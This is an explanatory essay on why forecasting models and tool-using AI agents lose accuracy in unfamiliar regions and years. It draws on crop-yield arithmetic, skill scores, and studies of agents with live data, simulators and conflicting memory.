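In an invented region, yields average 3.5 tonnes per hectare with a standard deviation of 0.4. In a drought year the yield is 2.3, so a forecast of 3.5 is 1.2 too high. A forecaster who always said 3.1 would be only 0.8 too high that year, but the average squared error over all years would double, from 0.16 to 0.32.

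A language model learns to predict text rather than to minimise squared error on harvests, so its most likely answer is the figure it associates most strongly with the question. But scoring rules other than squared error also favour the middle of the range. If a test counts any answer within a fixed margin as right, the best guess is the figure with the most past harvests within that margin. When droughts are rare and severe, that figure is usually a little above the mean, and so even further from a drought year's yield.

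The number "2023" helps a text-only model only if it can recall something it read about that year's harvest.

### How much a signal about the year helps

A rainfall record changes the best guess to the average yield in years with similar rainfall. If yield and rainfall are related by a straight line, with correlation ρ, then

forecast = μ + ρσz

typical error = σ√(1 − ρ²)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the year's rainfall differs from its own average. With ρ = 0.8, the typical error in the invented region falls from 0.40 to 0.24. The table gives other values. Its last column assumes that yields and rainfall both follow a bell curve.

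| Correlation of signal with yield | Typical error (t/ha) | Average forecast for years that yielded 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 2.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, the best possible forecasts predict on average only 0.77 tonnes of the 1.2-tonne loss, because they have to allow for some dry years turning out better than the rainfall suggests. So a model that understates the worst losses may still be using its data well.

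Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in EO-WM, a model that is not a language model and forecasts satellite images of vegetation from earlier images and weather records. One of its settings amplifies the effect of unusual weather on the forecast. Normally, the differences it predicted between two years at the same place were about 69% as large as the real ones. With that setting at its strongest, they were almost exactly as large as the real ones, but the forecast images became less accurate.

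The gain in the table comes from the signal, and an ordinary statistical model can use that signal too. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

### Missing information or overfitting

A model that forecasts the right region's average without any information about the year lacks an input. More training on earlier years wouldn't supply that year's rainfall. This differs from overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

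Using the wrong region's average would count as overfitting. A model trained on a richer region might always forecast 4.5 tonnes for the region that averages 3.5. Its typical error would be √(0.16 + 1) = 1.08 tonnes, and its forecasts would be too high in nearly every year. With the right average, the errors would cancel out over time.

A test on a single year can't separate the two errors. If a model forecasts a yield of 3.5 and the harvest is 2.3, it may have predicted the region's correct average in a drought year, or another region's average where 2.3 is normal. AgriWorld's temporal test covered only 2023, so even with a full list of the wrong yield estimates, we would need to compare each one with its region's average to tell the errors apart.

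A model could also overfit by ignoring a signal it was given, perhaps because the weather hardly varied in its training data. Researchers can check for this by changing the signal, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether the forecast changes. Luo and colleagues built such a test from 422 pairs of satellite records. The records in each pair show the same place at the same time of year, starting from a similar state, but in years with different weather. EO-WM predicted the direction of the difference correctly 65% of the time, compared with 56% for Earthformer, an older model that received the same weather data, and about 50% for guessing. In a separate test on the European summer of 2018, Earthformer's error in predicting the size of the vegetation loss grew from 0.22 for the mildest cases to 0.31 for the most severe, on a vegetation index whose maximum is 1.

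Language models can misread the evidence they are given without falling back on an average prediction. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models extracts from old German chronicles and newspapers and asked how warm the month had been, from −3 to +3 relative to a local historical baseline. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the best simple word-counting method on correlation with the right answers, at 0.32, but its average error was 1.72 points, compared with 0.90 for word counting. Its answers were 0.94 points too warm on average. It rated a report of an ice jam in January 1942 at +2.5 when the right answer was −3, so predicting an average month, 0, would have been much closer.

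Part of that error may come from an unfamiliar scale, since the word-counting method was trained on about 4,000 labelled extracts and Gemini was given none. Adding three similar examples to the prompt reduced Gemini's error to 1.44.

In all six models, the ratings became warmer relative to the truth as the extracts became more recent, by 0.13 to 0.34 points a century. This trend explains only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors. Removing explicit dates barely changed the trend in the four models that Creanga and Dinu retested. They conclude that the models apply a present-day assumption of warmth regardless of the text. But a fixed assumption should shift the ratings for every century by about the same amount, so the models were probably also responding to something that changes with the period, such as the spelling.

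### High accuracy without skill

Forecasters distinguish accuracy from skill. In JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group, accuracy is how closely forecasts match what happened, while skill is the improvement over a simple reference forecast. With climatology as the reference and MSE standing for the average squared error,

skill score = 1 − MSE / MSE(climatology)

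A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, always forecasting the average scores 0, and any forecast worse than the average scores below 0. The formula is the same as for R², but uses climatology instead of the mean of the test results. The US government often uses a 30-year average as the reference, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*. In the invented region, a signal with a correlation of 0.8 gives a skill score of 0.64, and always forecasting the richer region's 4.5 tonnes gives −6.25.

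A forecast can be very accurate yet have no skill. Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* uses the example of summer in Los Angeles, where it rains on about one day in a hundred. Someone who forecasts "no rain" every day is right about 99% of the time but misses every wet day.

The same thing can happen with yields. Suppose a test accepts any answer within 0.5 tonnes of the truth. If yields follow a bell curve, a model that always predicts 3.5 tonnes is right in 79% of years. It is wrong in the drought year, so its accuracy falls to zero. A large drop in accuracy between ordinary years and 2023 could therefore occur even if the model never had any skill at predicting how yields vary from year to year.

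Combining results from different regions can make a model with no skill look good. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands with different climates and unpredictable daily weather. They drew random forecasts from each island's usual range of temperatures, pooled the results and calculated three common skill scores. All three rose as the difference between the islands' average temperatures grew, though the forecasts contained no information about any particular day.

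For an example with yields, suppose a second region averages 2.5 tonnes, also with a standard deviation of 0.4. A model that predicts each region's own average has an average squared error of 0.16. Predicting the combined average of 3.0 for both regions gives an error of 0.41, so the model's skill score against that baseline is 0.61. That is almost as high as the score for the good rainfall signal, even though the model uses only each region's average. Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for each climate before averaging.

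### What models remember about climate

*Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence that language models reproduce averages more accurately than changes. The researchers asked a range of models without tools for the mean July temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 points on land. They compared the answers with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

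GPT-5 had the lowest root-mean-square error, at 3.49 °C. Most models had errors between 3 and 6 °C. GPT-5's error was 1.93 °C for points below 500 metres, which were the majority, but more than 11 °C for points above 2,500 metres.

Place names also helped. In the 13 configurations tested both ways, the error was on average 27% higher with coordinates alone than with the country, region and city named too. For GPT-5-mini the error rose from 3.68 to 5.57 °C, but several other models did about equally well without the names. The comparison didn't include the full GPT-5.

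Kuznetsov and colleagues then asked the models how much July temperatures had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C of warming, close to the actual 1.05 °C, but the geographic pattern in its answers had almost no correlation with the real one. Mistral Small 3.1, a smaller model, gave about 0.8 °C nearly everywhere, which is similar to predicting an average year every time.

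The team's explanation is that, outside scientific publications, people seldom write about temperature trends in particular places. A model's training text can include many descriptions of a town's climate but nothing about how that climate has changed. This supports the idea that models store averages better than changes.

The comparison isn't quite even, however, because temperature changes over time are much smaller than the differences between places. July temperatures differ by tens of degrees between the Sahara and Greenland, so a model with an error of 3 °C can still draw a recognisable map. If it estimated the change by subtracting one recalled temperature from another, errors of that size could hide a pattern of warming that averages only about 1 °C. Errors common to both periods would cancel out, but the remaining errors could still be large enough to hide the pattern.

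The study also doesn't test forecasting, and Kuznetsov and colleagues say they make no claim about predictive ability. All the questions concerned past averages over 25 or 30 years rather than a single unusual year, and the models received no weather records. A model that can't recall how Mato Grosso has warmed might still estimate a harvest there well if given that season's rainfall.

### Was 2023 unusual everywhere?

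El Niño was present for only part of 2023, which Zhang and colleagues call "The El Niño Year". *Global Climate statement 2023* (UNCCD, 2024), issued through the UN's convention on desertification, describes La Niña, the opposite phase, as lasting from mid-2020 to early 2023. The early stages of El Niño followed between April and June, and it was still developing at the end of the year.

This timing matters where the growing season crosses the new year, as it does in Mato Grosso and Malawi. The soybeans that farmers in Mato Grosso harvested in early 2023 had grown before El Niño began, and those that grew during it weren't ready until early 2024. A test that labels harvests by calendar year could therefore count yields from the season before El Niño as El Niño yields.

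The weather in parts of South America was unusual in the second half of 2023. *State of the climate in Latin America and the Caribbean 2023* (2024), from the WMO, the UN's weather agency, attributes the year's drought, heat, wildfires and extreme rainfall, which affected food security, to the combination of El Niño and long-term warming. *Low latency global carbon budget reveals a continuous decline of the land* (2025) reports extensive drought in the Amazon in late 2023 and unprecedented carbon emissions from fires in Brazil and Venezuela. These regional conditions don't show how much a particular farm lost, because yields also depend on when the dry weeks came and whether the farmer could irrigate.

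El Niño affects weather differently across regions. It typically brings more rain to southern South America, the southern United States, central Asia and the Horn of Africa, and can bring severe drought to Australia, Indonesia and parts of southern Asia, according to the WMO's May 2023 outlook, as reported in Global Issues' *New temperature records, food security threats likely as El Niño looms* (2023). For Africa, *Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) estimates that it makes the growing season drier on 75% of cropland and hotter on 95%. The effects are strongest in southern Africa and the Sahel, while parts of eastern Africa get wetter. These are averages over several El Niños, so conditions in a given region may have differed in 2023.

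USDA NASS's *Crop Production 2023 Summary* (2024) estimated the 2023 US maize yield at a record 177.3 bushels per acre, up from 173.4 in 2022. Indiana had record yields of both maize and soybeans, according to USDA NASS's *Indiana Annual Crop Summary* (2024), and no state had a record low for maize. In Farm Policy News' *USDA projects record 2023 corn yield* (2024), a USDA official described the national record as "slightly below trend". A record yield can be below trend because yields have risen over the decades. That rise would also make a plain average of past harvests too low, so the reference forecast for a skill score should follow the trend.

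A model that forecast the trend for American maize in 2023 would have been nearly right at the national level. If AgriWorld's 2023 fields were mostly in the Midwest, they may have had few unusual losses for a model to miss, and the text-only model's low score would need another explanation.

Information about the coming year was also available early. *Very early warning of a moderate-to-strong El Niño in 2023* (2023) appeared in January, before American farmers had planted their maize. But such a forecast alone may not improve a yield estimate much. If El Niño's strength correlated at 0.3 with yields in the invented region, knowing it would reduce the typical error only from 0.40 to 0.38 tonnes. Rainfall measured near the field during the season should usually improve the estimate more.

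## Does access to live data reduce the loss?

It is reasonable to expect live data to reduce an agent's loss of accuracy in a new place or year, but this depends on assumptions that hold only for some tasks. A rainfall record can help an agent predict a bad harvest, and a local crop calendar can stop it from using another region's dates. Zhang and colleagues explain their reflective agent's results in Brazil and in 2023 by its access to such data.

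### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises:

1. The right answer depends on conditions that vary by place and date, such as rainfall or a crop's stage of growth.
2. The agent can obtain measurements of those conditions when it needs them.
3. The step from the measurements to the answer is the same everywhere.

If all three are true, an agent that has learned the step in Iowa can apply it in Mato Grosso, where only the numbers are new.

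The step from weather data to the right answer changes when local practice, crop varieties or rules differ. Irrigation can weaken the link between rain and harvest, as Chakravarty suggested for the Prairie Gateway. A fast-ripening variety is ready weeks before a slow one in the same weather. A government ban on planting before a certain date changes the right planting advice but does not appear in weather data.

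This premise could hold if we added irrigation, variety and regulations to the list of conditions, but the agent would then need data on them, which is often harder to find than rainfall data. AgroAskAI, a farm adviser with access to weather forecasts and historical weather records, illustrates the difficulty. Cantonjos and Biswas (2026) compared it with ordinary ChatGPT on 20 inputs and judged its advice more practical overall, for example on harvesting water in Kitui, Kenya. But only ChatGPT named Kenyan support programmes for farmers. The comparison was qualitative, so it gives no estimate of accuracy.

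Some conditions can't be measured because they haven't happened yet. For example, a yield forecast made in June depends on rain in August. Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agri-SCHOLAR* that even the best machine-learned weather models have skill for only about two weeks, while a crop takes 90 to 150 days to grow.

The argument also depends on the agent using its data well. AgriWorld's one-shot agent had the same tools as the reflective one and still lost 45% of its accuracy in Brazil. *AgriGym* (2026), a test of agents that advise farmers, found that acceptable answers don't always come from a sound process.

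Data can raise accuracy without reducing the loss. Measured in percentage points, the loss shrinks only if the data help more on new material than on familiar material. On the news questions in Daily Oracle, supplying earlier articles generally raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell on questions about later years.

### Tools in cities absent from training

A test on cities allows this comparison for a new place. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reasoning with Tool-Augmented Evidence for Urban Region Profiling* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes UrbanAgent, a system built to estimate the carbon emissions, population and economic output of a single square kilometre. Its four agents each see one kind of input: a satellite image, a written description, a list of nearby places, or data on the shapes and heights of buildings. The agents can search the web and look up how brightly an area is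 lit at night. The agent with the satellite image can also enlarge part of it or fetch images from 2015 and 2020. Much of this data is archived rather than live.

The team trained the agents on places around the world, then tested them on similar places and on 200 locations in Japan, Norway, Madagascar and Mexico, all in cities absent from the training data. The table shows the published R² scores averaged over the three quantities and, for agents working alone, over the four kinds of input. The team built the agents from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model. UrbanCLIP is a conventional model that learns from satellite images and text and uses no tools.

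| System | Familiar data | Unseen cities | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no tools | 0.244 | 0.239 | 2.1% |
| Trained agents with tools, working alone | 0.334 | 0.308 | 7.8% |
| The same agents working together | 0.638 | 0.609 | 4.5% |
| UrbanCLIP | 0.507 | 0.442 | 12.9% |

Tools and training together added 0.090 to the score on familiar data but only 0.069 in the unseen cities, so the loss between the two settings grew.

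Hao and colleagues hadn't trained the plain model on any of these places, so the "unseen" cities were no newer to it than the others. Its tiny loss therefore suggests that the two sets of locations were about equally hard, and isn't evidence of robustness. The trained agents probably lost more because the relations they learned in training held less well elsewhere.

The results for estimating population from a list of nearby places fit this explanation closely. The trained agent's R² fell from 0.291 on familiar data to 0.120 in the unseen cities, while the plain model's fell only from 0.259 to 0.224. In the new cities, the agent with tools and training did worse than the model with neither. The number of shops and offices per resident may differ between countries. Hao and colleagues similarly note that night lights can be bright in a tourist district where few people live, so an agent can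 retrieve an accurate reading there and still overestimate the population.

UrbanCLIP lost more accuracy than the agents did, which is some evidence that tools reduce the loss. But it differs from the agents in nearly every other way, and it still scored higher in the unseen cities than the agents working alone.

Working together nearly doubled the agents' scores, partly because the combined system sees all four kinds of input, while each agent alone sees one. The system also has a final stage trained to turn the agents' findings into a number. AgentFusion, a simpler method of merging several agents' estimates, scored 0.482 on familiar data and 0.472 in the unseen cities, so much of the improvement probably comes from combining the evidence and the rest from the exchanges between agents.

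The best estimate of the tools' own contribution comes from an ablation of UrbanAgent, in which switching them off lowered performance by about 13% on average, less than removing the collaboration did. That average doesn't show whether the tools mattered more in unfamiliar cities. The agents probably didn't just look up the answers, because the correct values are estimates for single square kilometres, converted to a scale from 0 to 9.9, and a web search usually returns figures for a whole city.

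A larger model without the tools can also outperform a small agent that has them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had none of this training, averaged 0.452 in the unseen cities from satellite images, while the small agent with tools averaged 0.285 from the same kind of input.

### A soybean farm with plenty of sensors

If missing measurements were the main problem, agents should do well on a farm that measures nearly everything. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics* tested nine kinds of agent on tasks at a soybean research farm, from single operations to managing a whole season. The test environment used the farm's sensors, machinery procedures, historical records and physical models of crop and soil behavior.

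Over a full season, agents without advice from human experts ended 34% below the "human-oracle" yield, the benchmark for expert management. Expert advice reduced the shortfall to 7%. The farm's sensors and models were available in both cases.

These figures show how far an agent can fall short even with plentiful measurements, but they don't measure the loss in a new region, because the farm stayed the same. A moisture sensor measures the soil's water content, but the agent still has to decide whether to irrigate today or wait, and the harvest that would reveal a mistake is months away. Yields and the correctness of the agents' actions both fell as the tasks got longer, so some of the shortfall may come from errors that accumulate over a season rather than from a gap in knowledge.

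The experts' advice could work in many places if it was mostly general agronomy, but agents would need new advice on every farm if it depended on local knowledge, such as which corner of a field floods or how the farm's variety responds to late sowing. At least part of the advice seems to have been general, because guidance from a language model specialised in agriculture also recovered some of the yield in the evaluation, though less than the human experts' advice did. Researchers could test how much local knowledge contributes by comparing advice from an agronomist who knows the farm with advice from one who has never seen it.

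Records of past harvests can supply some local knowledge without an expert. *Agent-Based Post-Hoc Correction of Agricultural Yield Forecasts* (2026) describes an agent that corrects a statistical model's forecast with tools based on farming practice. One tool finds earlier plots that had a similar season, so the agent can check their yields. This gives the agent evidence of how local conditions relate to yield, which a sensor reading alone does not provide. However, the tool requires a history of the farm, which a newcomer to the region may not have.

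### Advice checked in a crop simulator

An agent doesn't have to know how weather affects a crop if it can run a simulation. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to APSIM, a widely used crop growth simulator. The agent reads research and local guidelines, writes a plan for the whole season, and runs it in APSIM. The simulator returns the yield and the crop's shortages of water and nitrogen, and the agent revises the plan up to four times.

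The team tested Agri-SAGE on maize in Mandya, a semi-arid district in southern India, using weather data from 2015 to 2024. The official guidelines, which fix the sowing date and fertiliser doses in advance, gave an average simulated yield of 8,110 kg per hectare. Three versions of the agent averaged 9,002 to 9,262 kg, or 11% to 14% more. The best version writes three alternative plans and compares them before running one.

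In 2019, a severe drought struck late in the season. Maize sown in mid-June, as the guidelines recommended, reached its most sensitive stage when the drought was at its worst. The best version of the agent sowed on 15 May, and its crop finished growing before the worst of the heat. The paper reports this version's advantage that year as 1,384 kg, but the yields in its case study, 8,825 kg against 7,022 kg, differ by 1,803 kg.

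A later paper by largely the same team notes that Agri-SAGE refined its plans using the observed weather of the whole season. A farmer in May 2019 could not have known about the drought. This feature leakage could explain much of the gain in the years when the agent looked most useful.

That later paper, by Charan and colleagues, tests a system without this flaw. Agri-SCHOLAR gives new advice each week, based on the weather so far, a simulated seven-day forecast with realistic errors, and, for the rest of the season, weather copied from the most similar earlier year. Over 11 maize seasons, average simulated yields were 15% higher than under the guidelines in an irrigated region and 22% higher in a rain-fed one. Useful gains are therefore possible without hindsight, but the two systems pursue different goals, so their results aren't directly comparable.

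In the irrigated region, the gain was smallest (7%) in 2018, when rain fell evenly through the season, and largest (29%) in 2023, when there was a long dry spell. We would expect this pattern if current data help most in unusual years. In 2023, the guidelines scheduled irrigation in weeks 0, 2 and 4, even though 332 mm of rain had fallen by week 4. Agri-SCHOLAR irrigated once, in week 6, after 11 dry days.

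But the two plans for 2023 also differed in fertiliser. According to the paper's text, the guidelines used about 77% more nitrogen, yet the listed doses add up to 150 kg per hectare under the guidelines and at least 180 kg under Agri-SCHOLAR. The extra nitrogen could account for some of the extra yield. Neither paper includes a better control, in which the same system plans with an average year's weather. That would isolate the value of knowing the current season.

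In Agri-SCHOLAR, language-model agents first read the local literature and set sensible limits on water and fertiliser for that week. A separate program then searches within those limits for the most profitable plan. As a control for agronomic knowledge, Charan and colleagues removed the limits but kept the same weather data and simulator. Average profit in the irrigated region fell by 76%. In one season, the program applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare in the first week, which looked profitable in the simulator under the expected weather but led to a loss under the real weather.

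Fixed limits taken from the regional guidelines did about as well as those the agents set, with profits 2.5% higher on average. Charan and colleagues object that some of the resulting plans were impractical, for example because they called for doses too small for a farmer to apply. Still, the result suggests that a few local rules of thumb can provide much of the knowledge needed.

The simulator, APSIM, also needs local information. Balasubramaniam and colleagues set it up for Mandya's red sandy soil and left out rice, the district's main staple, because APSIM has few rice models adapted to local conditions. A simulator can apply the same equations in Brazil and India, but only after someone has fitted them to each region's soils and crop varieties.

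### Trading without the headlines

Fresh information can also be accurate, relevant and timely, yet make no difference to the result. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had language models trade 56 large American stocks in three past periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. Every fifth trading day, a program gave each model prices, market indicators and up to three recent headlines per stock, and the model returned its orders. The simulation showed each headline only after its publication time and carried out the orders at the next morning's opening prices.

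In 18 runs with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Wang removed the headlines. In another 18, he gave each stock the headlines of a different company, with the names changed to match. The table compares both sets with normal runs of the same model in the same period, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Change to the news | Difference in total return | Difference in five-day result per decision |
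|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 points (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another stock's headlines | −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 points (−0.05 to +0.38) |

Removing the headlines or replacing them with another company's had no measurable effect on returns or on the quality of decisions. The intervals are wide enough that the headlines may still have added a few points over a period. The agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines, but giving them the wrong company's headlines had no clear effect on it.

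News was the stated reason for 29% of the models' decisions in the normal runs. In the wider study, all five models that traded actively were more likely to buy stocks with favourable news. But favourable news had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with a stock's performance relative to the market over the next five days.

The likely reason is that other investors had already reacted. Many companies publish their results after the market closes, and the price has adjusted by the next morning. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock after good company news and betting against it after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date alone, but some trades used a closing price set before the news came out. With correct timing, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. These companies were among the most closely watched in the world, and prices of small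 stocks may adjust more slowly.

A new signal is useful to the extent that it predicts the part of the outcome that the agent can't already predict. In the earlier example of the invented region, a rainfall record with a correlation of 0.8 reduced the typical error by 40%. If we treat Wang's 0.004 as an ordinary correlation, the same formula gives a reduction of less than 0.001%.

Live data is more promising for farming than for trading because rainfall can still help predict a harvest however many people know about it. But an agent that learned from rain-fed farms could be misled by a correct rainfall record it fetched for an irrigated farm, unless it also found out about the irrigation.

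## Why can an agent with live data still get a new place or date wrong?

Even when local data would lead to the right answer, an agent can still get a question wrong. It has to do six things before the data can help:

1. Decide to fetch data.
2. Ask for the right place and dates.
3. Find that data exist there.
4. Use a tool that is valid there.
5. Give the result more weight than its memory.
6. Let the result change the final answer.

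### How small failures add up

If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, all six succeed 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time. If each succeeds 85% of the time, all six succeed 38% of the time. These figures assume that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. If the same questions failed at every step, the overall success rates would be 95% and 85%. If no question failed at more than one step, they would be 70% and 10%.

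An agent that fails at some step may still know the answer from memory. Let c be the share of questions that get through all six steps, and m the share that the agent would answer correctly from memory. If the data always give the right answer, and the agent falls back on memory whenever a step fails, then

accuracy = c + (1 − c) × m

loss in a new region = (1 − c) × (m in the familiar region − m in the new region)

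Suppose memory is right 80% of the time in the familiar region and 20% of the time in the new one. Without live data, the agent loses 60 percentage points of accuracy in the new region. With c = 74% it loses 16 points, and with c = 38% it loses 37. An agent can therefore lose accuracy in a new region even if its tools work equally well there, because memory makes up for fewer of their failures.

### Deciding to fetch data, and what to ask for

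Agents often misjudge when information has gone out of date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with 1,864 conversations covering 76 situations, from archive records that hardly change to share prices that change within seconds. In each conversation, the agent has already fetched information that would answer the user's next question if it were still current.

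The team made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should fetch the information again or answer from what it had. The team kept the 3,016 versions that the judges were confident about.

Each of the 18 models received a score that averaged two rates: how often it called a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always called a tool, or never did, would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps on the messages, and no model scored above 65% with them.

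Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, whether or not people thought it necessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, so they may have been using the number of messages as a rough measure of time. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, they mentioned a timestamp less than 4% of the time. A general reminder that time passes had little or no effect. Detailed examples of when to fetch data helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models.

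These scores measure agreement with people's preferences, so they don't show how many answers were wrong. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones seem better at this step. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a clock tool and asked for advice that depended on the date. Four models checked the clock in 157 of 168 responses when the user didn't mention the date, and in only 30 of 168 when the user did. The fifth checked it once in 42 responses. This was probably an easier test, because the agents had no earlier clock reading to mistake for a current one.

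An agent that decides to fetch data can still request the wrong data. Cheng and colleagues counted every attempted call, including those with wrong inputs, so their scores don't measure whether agents requested the right data. AgriWorld's agents got an error message when they used a wrong column name, but a request for the wrong place or season usually doesn't produce one. There is a Santa Maria in southern Brazil and another in California, and a weather service can return valid records for either. A calendar year of rainfall is also a valid record for Malawi, even though the growing season there crosses the new year.

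### Missing data and unsuitable tools

The poorest countries report far less weather data than international standards require. The *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) from SOFF, a UN fund that pays for weather stations, shows that only 9% of the required surface stations in the least developed countries and small island states report to the agreed standard. The figure is 13% for upper-air stations, which measure conditions above the ground. In 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, only seven surface stations report.

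The standard calls for surface stations no more than 200 km apart. If the required stations formed an even grid with that spacing and only 9% of them reported, the reporting stations would be about 670 km apart on average. Rain can vary widely between neighbouring farms, so a reading from that far away would be a poor guide to rainfall in a particular field.

Africa has especially large gaps in station coverage. WMO's *Closing the gap in observations* describes the density of surface stations there as "far below global standards". In the first half of 2023, African countries raised the number of surface stations they had designated for the global network from 589 to 1,045, according to WMO's *Africa Increases Designation of GBON Stations*. But designation only registers a station for the network and doesn't guarantee data from it. Many stations in poor countries are out of service or report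 irregularly.

Missing stations also make forecasts worse. Experiments by a European forecasting centre, cited by SOFF, found that more observations in data-scarce regions could reduce forecast errors by over 30% in Africa and by up to 20% in the Pacific islands. An agent that fetches a forecast for Malawi may therefore get a less accurate one than for France, in the same format and with no warning.

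The reporting figures are limited evidence about agents because they cover only stations that share data internationally to a set standard. A national weather service may hold other records, and satellites and reconstructions such as ERA5 provide estimates for places without a station. The figures also don't help explain the accuracy that AgriWorld's agents lost in Brazil, which belongs to neither group of countries.

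In the earlier example, suppose the right record exists for only half of the questions about the new region, while every other step still succeeds 95% of the time. The share of those questions that get through all six steps then falls from 74% to 39%, and the accuracy loss grows from 16 points to 44.

Written sources may be just as uneven. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to identify features of rituals, such as dancing or fasting, described in 567 passages by anthropologists. Six models read the passages, while Perplexity Sonar, the only one that could search the web, received only the names of the ritual and culture and the source's author, date and title. Sonar did significantly better on European rituals than on those from Africa, Asia, Oceania or any part of the Americas. The paper's text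 extends this result to every other region, but its list of significant differences omits the Middle East and Australia, which had few passages.

Goodall and colleagues suggest that the web may contain fuller sources on European cultures. They didn't test this, and Perplexity Sonar may instead have learned more about Europe in training. The European rituals don't seem to have been easier to classify in general, because none of the models given the passages showed the same broad advantage for Europe. But there were only 23 European passages, and Perplexity Sonar's overall F1 score was only 0.19 to 0.23 out of 1. Running the same model without web search would show whether the search caused the difference.

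When the data do exist, the tool that interprets them may not suit the place or season. For example, an agent that used the crop-labelling model Prithvi on images taken outside the growing season would often get a wrong crop map with little sign of a problem. Developers could reduce this risk by making a tool reject requests for regions or months in which they had not tested it.

### When data and memory disagree

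An agent may fetch the right data and still rely on its memory instead. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models questions from tests of maths, science and general knowledge. The models answered each question twice, first from memory alone and then using only tools.

GPT-4o's two answers disagreed on 14.1% of the questions, the lowest rate of the seven models. The highest was 83.2%, for a small version of Llama 3. The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but the seven published rates average 39.9%.

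When GPT-4o's answer from memory disagreed with the tool's, the tool was right about half the time, memory was right about a fifth of the time, and both were wrong in the remaining cases. For Qwen2.5 72B, memory was right more often than the tool. Always trusting the tool would therefore have helped GPT-4o but hurt Qwen2.5.

The team then asked the models to settle the disagreements. GPT-4o kept its remembered answer in 41.9% of the cases where the tool was right, and took the tool's answer in 41.7% of the cases where memory was right. That is only slightly better than choosing at random. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper elsewhere describes them as shares of all the model's answers.

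An agent that keeps its remembered answer over correct data should lose more accuracy in a new region, where its memory is wrong more often. If memory were wrong on 80% of questions and the tool were always right, an agent that kept its remembered answer at GPT-4o's rate would reject correct data on about a third of all questions.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that this kind of conflict lowers performance whenever a task requires knowledge. They identified the answers that each of six models gave consistently to a set of questions. They then gave each model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party.

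Contradictory passages hardly affected the models' ability to copy a sentence, but when the models had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its training. Plausible contradictions also lowered the scores, and these are closer to what an agent faces when its training suggests an October harvest and it reads that soybeans in Mato Grosso ripen in February.

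The models also had trouble ignoring a passage they were given. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory alone, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with one that contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. A plausible but wrong record, such as rainfall from the wrong Santa Maria, could therefore mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

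Researchers can test whether memory interferes with the use of retrieved information by training a model that has memorised less. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels, so their models learned few facts about them. They also trained ordinary models of the same design on the original text. When both answered questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages, the models trained on the labelled text scored 63.4 against the ordinary models' 52.8 on a set of trivia questions, and 44.9 against 35.7 on a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The gain in checking factual claims was smaller, at 84.2 against 79.6.

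The models were small, with at most 3 billion weights, and the team fine-tuned all of them for each test. The results support the idea that remembered facts can interfere with the use of evidence, but the effect may differ in larger models. The approach would also remove useful knowledge, such as which hemisphere Brazil is in, unless the agent could look it up.

Tools can also make an agent less accurate where its memory is good. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a web search tool, a code tool and a file reader. Its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a set of tasks that usually require tools, but fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The team attributes the drop to the model searching indiscriminately and letting the results override correct memories. When the model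 reasoned before acting, it did better on GPQA both with and without tools, but the tools still lowered its score from 50.0% to 45.5%.

An agent in a new region should trust data over its memory only when the data are more likely to be right. This is hard for it to judge, because it is least able to spot bad records in regions it knows little about.

### When the answer ignores the data

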